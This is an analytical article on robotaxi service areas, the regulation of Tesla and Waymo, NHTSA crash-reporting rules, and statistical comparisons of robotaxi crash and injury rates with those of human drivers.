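Tesla's maps now cover more land than Waymo's did in spring, and perhaps nearly as many people. Waymo still gives far more rides, so a large map is weak evidence of a large service. In San Antonio, for example, Tesla's opening map was more than four times the size of Waymo's 59 square miles, but Waymo's cars went to the airport and Tesla's did not, according to Schock. On the morning Tesla's service opened there, the volunteers at Robotaxi Tracker had not yet logged any Tesla robotaxis in the city.

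### What the states allow

Texas does not tell an authorized company which streets to serve. Tesla could open in El Paso tomorrow without asking the city.

Florida is at least as permissive. Under a 2019 law, a fully autonomous car can operate with nobody aboard if it can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop when its system fails. A ride-hailing network must also carry at least $1 million of insurance. Florida doesn't require a series of driverless permits as California does, and its cities can't impose their own. Yet Tesla's three Florida service areas total only 109 square miles, in metropolitan areas with nearly 13 million residents.

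California splits the regulation of self-driving cars between two agencies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport.

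Tesla holds California's permit for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver. It also has a CPUC charter-party permit, the kind limousine companies use, which lets its employees carry paying passengers in the Bay Area. Neither permit allows driverless rides, and by the end of 2025 Tesla had not applied for the ones that do. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles to the state from 2020 to 2024. It describes FSD (Supervised) as driver assistance, so miles driven with it don't count as autonomous testing.

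Under California's rules, a Tesla can't legally carry a paying rider with nobody at the wheel until the company completes a permit process, which Tesla had not begun. Waymo went through the same process and now serves San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the rules alone don't explain why Tesla hadn't started. Tesla may have decided that Texas was a better use of its staff, or it may have doubted that it could meet California's requirements. Its permit record fits either explanation.

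### Which limits Tesla chose

Tesla enlarged its Austin map from about 20 square miles to 689 without any loosening of Texas's rules, so regulation does not explain the boundaries of its service there. Nationally, regulation does limit Musk's ambition to scale quickly, as Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reported in June.

Tesla also chose where in Houston to begin, with the same state permission as Waymo. Its first zone was nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, around suburbs such as Jersey Village, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). Waymo's first zone was about the same size, 25 square miles, but started from downtown, Electrek reported.

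Airports are a less certain case. Their operators usually control commercial pickups, so a missing terminal may reflect an unfinished negotiation. Tesla itself chose to avoid highways, whether over safety concerns or to test in stages. In Las Vegas, Tesla has approval but has not launched, which suggests that its own readiness is now the main limit.

### The Cybercab's federal certification

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal government does not approve designs before they go on sale, but NHTSA can check compliance afterward. Some standards, such as those on brake pedals and mirrors, were written for cars with drivers. Zoox asked NHTSA for permission to use vehicles without such controls and got it in July, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026).

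Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, and NHTSA's audit of that certification covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. In its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

The argument for Tesla's approach is that pedals exist for drivers to press, and the Cybercab has no driver. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA is rewriting eight rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and has said the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. NHTSA would have less need to rewrite the rules if they already did not apply to driverless cars. This does not settle the legal question, because an agency may also rewrite a rule to make it clearer.

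In mid-September NHTSA followed up with a Special Order that required answers under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026). The order contained 21 requests. The deadline was first 30 September (dpa-AFX, *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification*, 2026) and later 30 October (EconoTimes, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*, 2026).

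Tesla had answered by 6 November, but the public version of its response contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge Tesla's reasoning. NHTSA appears to have announced no decision by early December. Tesla opened Cybercab service in Dallas on 19 November and had 1,224 Cybercabs on the Texas register by 4 December, more vehicles than NHTSA estimated for the whole audit.

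The outcome affects the size of the fleet more than the area it serves, because Model Ys can serve the same streets. If NHTSA rejected the certification and Tesla had to rely on an exemption, it would be limited to 2,500 Cybercabs a year, or 2% of the Cybercab line's installed capacity. A fleet of a million Cybercabs would then be impossible until the rules changed. The states could not solve the problem alone, because Texas and Florida both require automated cars to comply with federal standards.

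### What California's trip reports show

Companies with CPUC permits for driverless passenger service must file quarterly reports on their trips. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2025) uses these reports to calculate passenger-miles, the number of people in the car multiplied by the distance they travel. Three people sharing a 5-mile ride add 15 passenger-miles. Empty driving and test rides don't count toward the total.

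Waymo's passengers in California traveled less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly 5 million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. The September figure is about an eighth of a mile per Californian. Waymo was already well known in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but it provided only a tiny part of the state's travel.

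These figures exclude Tesla's Bay Area rides because those run under the charter-party permit, with a human driver. The data also arrives months late, which is a drawback when a fleet doubles in five weeks.

Texas and Florida publish nothing comparable to California's reports, and the Texas register lists vehicles but not trips. If Texas required the same reports, anyone could see how far passengers had traveled in Tesla's cars each month. To measure the population served, the state would also need to collect waiting times and the number of requests and completed rides for each neighborhood. A neighborhood inside the service area where nobody could get a car would then show requests but no completed rides.

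## What the crash records can show

Mileage and maps show how much a robotaxi service drives and where, but not how safely. The only national record of safety is the set of crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, which publishes them monthly. The reports show that a crash happened and roughly how serious it was. They don't include mileage, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Comparing that rate with human driving would also require a count of human crashes collected under the same rules, which nobody has.

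### What companies must report

Companies file crash reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 and narrowed in June 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. A car can be "involved" without touching anything, for example if it brakes oddly and two other cars collide. The company must report the crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

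For cars at Level 3 and above, which include robotaxis without a human driver, the deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- The company has five days if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- It has until the 15th of the next month for other crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. Below $1,000, it must still report if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

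A company must report when its robotaxi bumps a parked car at 1 mph, but not when another driver bumps the robotaxi at that speed.

The reporting rule for Level 2 cars is much looser and covers only crashes that involve a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 driver-assistance crashes involving Teslas in July 2026, four of them fatal. These crashes involved customers' cars, so they don't belong in the robotaxi record. The two records can't be compared crash for crash either, because a customer's 1 mph scrape wouldn't appear in the Level 2 data.

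A report contains what the company has heard, which may be unverified. News of a crash can come from the car's own data, a rider's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must update a serious report when it learns something new, but it does not have to seek out new information. Tesla amended a July 2025 report five months later to add minor injuries and a hospitalization, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), so any injury count made before then would have omitted them.

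### What companies may withhold

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Outsiders need the narrative most, because without it they often can't tell whether a robotaxi hit a bus or was hit by one.

Tesla withheld every narrative for most of its first year, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed ones. In May 2026 Electrek reported that Tesla had refiled its older reports and made public all 17 narratives from July 2025 to March 2026. The list on EVwire, an electric-vehicle news site, gives an average speed of 5.9 mph. In several of the crashes, the Tesla was already stopped when another vehicle, a scooter, a bus or a pedicab hit it. If the average includes only the Tesla's speed, it makes the crashes look a little milder than they were, since a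 stopped car hit at 40 mph would count as zero.

The company writes the narratives, so publishing them doesn't settle every question. Electrek (2026) found a contradiction in a report on a June crash in an Austin parking lot. In the narrative, the Tesla came to a stop before an SUV reversed into it, but the coded field for the Tesla's movement reads "Backing". Whether the Tesla or the SUV caused the crash may depend on which entry is right.

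When NHTSA moved to renew the program in May 2026, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the renewal but objected to the redactions. Some of the program's gaps exist because NHTSA collects the reports to find possible defects, which it can investigate using the full text, rather than to rank companies.

### Why the counts need miles

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. It therefore warns that a company with more crashes may simply drive many more miles. It also warns that several reports can describe the same crash.

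A count of crashes in customers' Teslas can easily mislead. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, counted 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Over a similar period, subscriptions to FSD (Supervised) grew by two-thirds, and the share of its miles driven in cities rose from 36% to 42%. More cars using the system and more driving on difficult city streets would explain some of the increase, but nobody can say how much without the mileage driven in each period.

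In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, published a study of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, IIHS found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind police would record. IIHS first discarded about a quarter of the reports because they were duplicates, described crashes off public roads or covered contacts too minor for a police report.

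IIHS could do this because Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS complained that other companies do not, and it wants NHTSA to require them to. Tesla has published driverless mileage weekly since October, which answers part of the complaint. Waymo also lists the federal report number of each crash in its results so that anyone can redo the count, but Tesla does not appear to do so.

### Tesla's 43 crashes

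Motorhead found 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal files from July 2025 through September 2026. A safety monitor was aboard in 19 of them. Two of those 19 crashes caused injuries, and one of the two led to a hospitalization. The other 24 involved driverless cars, and one led to a hospitalization.

Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor by the end of September. Dividing that mileage by the 24 reported crashes gives about one crash per 83,000 miles, or 12 per million miles.

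With so few crashes, luck could move that rate a good deal. Suppose that crashes happen independently at a steady rate of λ per million miles. The number of crashes in *m* million miles then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*m*. To work backward from the count to the rate, a common method starts with the Jeffreys prior, which gives each possible rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ and so assumes very little in advance. After *k* crashes, the plausible values of λ follow a gamma distribution:

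λ ~ Gamma(*k* + ½, *m*).

For *k* = 24 and *m* = 2, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 7.9 to 17.6 crashes per million miles, or from one per 127,000 miles to one per 57,000.

The 19 crashes with monitors can't be turned into a reliable rate per mile. By July Tesla had driven about 2.1 million paid miles with an employee aboard, but that total includes the Bay Area. If the cars there run at Level 2, Tesla doesn't have to report their minor crashes, so dividing 19 by 2.1 million would make the monitored service look too safe. The best available substitute is an estimate by EVXL, an electric-vehicle news site, of 14 crashes in about 800,000 Austin miles up to early 2026.

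| Robotaxi driving | Reported crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, Austin, to early 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | 17.5 | 10 to 29 |
| Driverless, through August 2026 | 18 | About 1 million | 18 | 11 to 28 |
| Driverless, September 2026 | 6 | About 1 million | 6 | 2.5 to 12 |
| Driverless, total | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 | 8 to 18 |

Removing the monitors made no clear difference to the crash rate, but this is not strong evidence that they were useless, because the software also changed between the two periods. Electrek noted in 2025 that nobody outside Tesla knew how many crashes the monitors had prevented.

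The driverless cars' crash rate per mile probably fell in September, although Motorhead describes their crashes as surging in August and September. Motorhead bases this on the monthly count, which rose from three to nine in August and was six in September. But the cars drove about as far in September as in all the previous months together, when they had 18 crashes. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would have happened only about 2% of the time. Late reports could still add to September's count, and some of the extra miles may have been test drives on easy streets.

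The files published by late November cover at most about a fifth of the 10 million miles Tesla had announced by 2 December. At 12 crashes per million miles, the remaining 8 million would add 96 reports, four times the number of driverless crash reports so far. Headlines about a jump in robotaxi crashes are therefore likely this winter, even if the cars are driving no worse.

### One crash every 57,000 miles

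In February 2026 several outlets reported that Tesla's Austin robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, a figure that comes from dividing 800,000 miles by 14 crashes. EVXL compared that with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which made the robotaxis' crash rate look almost nine times as high. The usual range in headlines was four to eight times as high.

The mileage was the first weak point, because the 800,000 figure was an estimate. Tesla's own total of paid miles in late January was 650,000, which would give one crash every 46,000 miles. Paid miles leave out empty trips, so the estimate could still be right.

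The benchmark for human drivers is a bigger problem. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) used three benchmarks and acknowledged that none matched perfectly. The first, one crash per 500,000 miles, includes only police-recorded crashes. The second, one per 200,000 miles, roughly allows for unreported fender-benders. The third, one per 229,000 miles, is Tesla's estimate for minor collisions.

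Tesla's 229,000 figure is an estimate for all American drivers based partly on data from Tesla owners. Tesla says it starts with a federal sample of crashes in which a passenger vehicle needed towing, and divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in those crashes to get a rate for major collisions. To get the rate for minor ones, it applies the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own customers when they drive manually.

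Another mismatch is between counting crashes and counting vehicles. When two cars collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. A robotaxi company's rate counts its vehicles that crash, so the human rate should count vehicles too. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 5.93 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number instead of the second makes it look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers.

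The calculation below starts from Tesla's driverless rate of 12 per million miles and corrects the comparison one step at a time:

| Comparison | Tesla | Human drivers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 12 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Counting vehicles instead of crashes | 12 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Assuming that half of human crashes go unreported, as IIHS does | 12 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
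| Dropping a quarter of Tesla's reports, as IIHS did with Waymo's | 9 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

The last two steps are rough. The one-quarter figure is Waymo's share, and Tesla's could be higher or lower. But the ratio falls from 6 to 1.4 without any change in how the cars drive, and two differences remain.

The national human crash rate includes many highway miles, where drivers crash less often per mile than on city streets, but Tesla's driverless cars have driven mostly in cities. Many robotaxi contacts are also too slight for a human driver to report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles and objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo says there is no reliable human figure to compare with that share, and Tesla has not published its own.

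The February method works badly, as applying it to Waymo shows. In autumn 2025 Electrek divided Waymo's 125 million driverless miles by 1,267 reports and got one crash every 98,600 miles. Against the benchmark of one every 500,000 miles, Waymo would crash five times as often as human drivers, yet IIHS found that it had far fewer crashes. Waymo's raw rate also falls inside the interval for Tesla's driverless cars, though many of Waymo's reports date from before the $1,000 threshold.

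Tesla's supporters adjust the count differently, by leaving out crashes that other people caused. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, describes two reports from mid-June to mid-July in which human drivers hit stationary Teslas. That is useful to know, but police totals for human drivers include people hit while waiting at a light, so dropping blameless crashes only from Tesla's count is unfair to human drivers. Fault is also hard to judge from a short narrative, since a car may get hit from behind because it stopped unexpectedly.

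The raw reports therefore can't show whether Tesla's robotaxis crash more or less often than people do. Injuries and airbag deployments are a better basis for comparison, because they are recorded more consistently for both robotaxis and human drivers.

### Tesla's report of zero injuries

Compton reported that Tesla said on its July 2026 earnings call that its driverless cars had gone 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla had already sent NHTSA reports of driverless crashes, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. Even if nobody had been hurt, the distance was too short to prove much. Live in the Future, an independent website, used a human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, people driving 380,000 miles would have about one injury crash on average, and none about a third of the time.

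Tesla's October safety report covers about 3.1 million miles up to 18 October. According to a machine-written DoNews summary, there were no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla calculated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

Those expected numbers look reasonable. They work out to 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmarks for Austin, where most of Tesla's driverless miles were driven, are higher, at 3.25 and 2.32, so Tesla could have made its cars look better by using them. But Waymo weights its benchmarks toward the parts of the city where its own cars drive most, and Tesla's cars may spend more time in quieter suburbs.

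The claim of zero injuries is harder to accept, because Motorhead found a driverless crash with a hospitalization in August or September, within the period Tesla's report covers. This crash may be the September pothole crash in Dallas.

Both documents could be accurate by their own definitions. The federal order covers alleged injuries, even if the company disputes them. Tesla compared its cars with police data, so it may have counted only injuries that police recorded, or left out a crash that involved no other road user. It may also have learned about the injury too late to include it. But Waymo counts any federal report that alleges an injury, and by that rule Tesla's total should be at least one. Tesla could explain the difference by publishing its definition and a list of the crashes it considered.

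### What zero events can prove

If human drivers average μ crashes over some distance, the chance that they have none over that distance is *e*^(−μ). That is about 1 in 8,000 for nine expected injury crashes and about 1 in 55 for four expected airbag crashes. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for Tesla's results, if the expected numbers are right.

The same formula gives a likely minimum for the improvement. A fleet that averages three events over a given distance has a 5% chance of recording none, so a fleet that recorded none is unlikely to have a true average above three. Three is a third of the nine injury crashes expected at the human rate, so the cars' injury crash rate is probably at least 67% lower than the human one. Three is also three-quarters of the four expected airbag crashes, so their airbag crash rate is probably at least 25% lower.

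One injury crash would weaken the result without overturning it. Human drivers who averaged nine injury crashes would have one or none only about once in 800 tries. Tesla's estimated injury rate would then be at least 47% below the human rate, instead of at least 67%. Live in the Future's claim that one incident "resets the clock" is too strong. With its benchmark, a fleet needs about 1.08 million miles to beat human drivers convincingly if it has no injury crashes, and about 1.7 million if it has one.

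The benchmark matters more than the single injury. If the streets Tesla chose were half as dangerous as it assumed, human drivers would have averaged 4.5 injury crashes there. They would have had one or none about 6% of the time, and no airbag crashes about 14% of the time. Tesla's record would still be encouraging, but it would no longer be strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers.

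Deaths are so rare that we can learn almost nothing about them from Tesla's 3.1 million miles. InsideEVs gives a US rate of 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average 0.04 deaths over that distance and would have none 96% of the time. Cars ten times as deadly would still have a 66% chance of no deaths. For a record with no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 97 deaths per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate.

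Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated the necessary distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Given a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than they are. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. At their early December pace, Tesla's robotaxis would need more than three years to reach 275 million.

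Waymo has driven about 275 million miles, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man died. The crash is weak evidence about Waymo's driving, but the 275-million-mile benchmark allows no deaths, whoever is at fault. Researchers therefore usually look at serious injuries, which are more common than deaths and often happen in the same kinds of crash.

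### Waymo's results and its critics

Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The serious-injury row means about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

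Waymo takes its own crash data from the federal reports and the human data from police records in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of roads it uses and leaves out freeways. It counts the vehicles involved instead of the crashes, and gives more weight to the human crash rate in neighborhoods where its cars drive more. For injuries, it assumes people fail to report 32% of crashes. It makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably slightly understates its advantage there.

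The 32% is a national estimate of under-reporting, and the rate may differ between cities. But even without the adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. In January 2026, according to CBS News, a child ran into the street from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The child had minor injuries, so Waymo's method counts this as an injury crash.

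The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo's cars can avoid running red lights, but they have less control over whether a distracted driver hits them from behind.

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, is not convinced by comparisons like these. In an article quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars without automatic braking, but for someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber, the equivalent trip would normally be with a sober adult in a fairly new car.

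Waymo accepts part of this. It says no public data exist for comparing its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, and that it can't adjust fully for the time of day. Its results show what happens when its cars join today's traffic.

Zipper's objection is strongest for minor crashes, where the records are poor. It is weaker for injuries because ride-hailing drivers would need less than a fifth of the average driver's injury rate to beat Waymo. They may well be safer than average, but probably not by that much. IIHS also got nearly the same result for injuries as Waymo did, which makes it less likely that Waymo's own choices produced the result.

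None of this evidence applies to Tesla. Its cars have different sensors and software, and its 3.1 million miles are about 1% of Waymo's total.

### From a small fleet to a large one

A good record in Austin is some evidence about how the cars will do in Orlando, but weaker evidence than a good record over the same number of miles in Orlando. The injury rate for human drivers in Waymo's data ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the difficulty of the streets varies more than threefold even among cities that one company chose to serve, none of which gets much snow.

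Waymo has some evidence that its safety record carries over to new cities. It added Atlanta to its published analysis in June (Waymo, 2026). By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there with 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Tesla may be able to show something similar once it has driven a few million miles in each of its newer cities.

Software updates also limit what the crash records can show. Tesla's 3.1 million miles cover about nine months, and the cars probably ran several versions of the software in that time. An update that fixes one mistake can introduce another. Miles driven with an old version are still relevant, because most of the system's behavior carries over, but they can't rule out a fault in a newer one.

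A large fleet also exposes rare faults. Suppose a certain kind of flooded underpass comes up once every 10 million miles on average, and the software always drives into it. Tesla's cars would have had a 73% chance of never encountering one in 3.1 million miles. A million cars, each driving 118 miles a day, would encounter about 12 every day.

Human drivers make different mistakes, so if one doesn't notice a chain across a driveway, others usually will. If a robotaxi misses the chain, every other robotaxi with the same software is likely to miss it too. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had caused collisions with chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News. The defect affected the whole fleet, but the company could also correct it in every car with one update.

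Shared defects also weaken the statistics, because the Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent. If a storm or a bad update can cause 50 crashes in a day, a fleet's record will look excellent until that day, and the true uncertainty is wider than the calculated interval.

A larger fleet gathers evidence about each new version faster. At December's pace, Tesla's robotaxis drive 2.3 million miles in about 10 days. If no airbags deployed over that distance, Tesla could be fairly confident that the new version's rate of airbag deployments was below the human rate. A million cars could cover RAND's 275 million miles in two or three days, but if the new version were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die over those miles. Tesla can reduce that risk by giving each version to a few hundred cars first. That trial would catch common faults but probably miss one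 that appears only once in tens of millions of miles.
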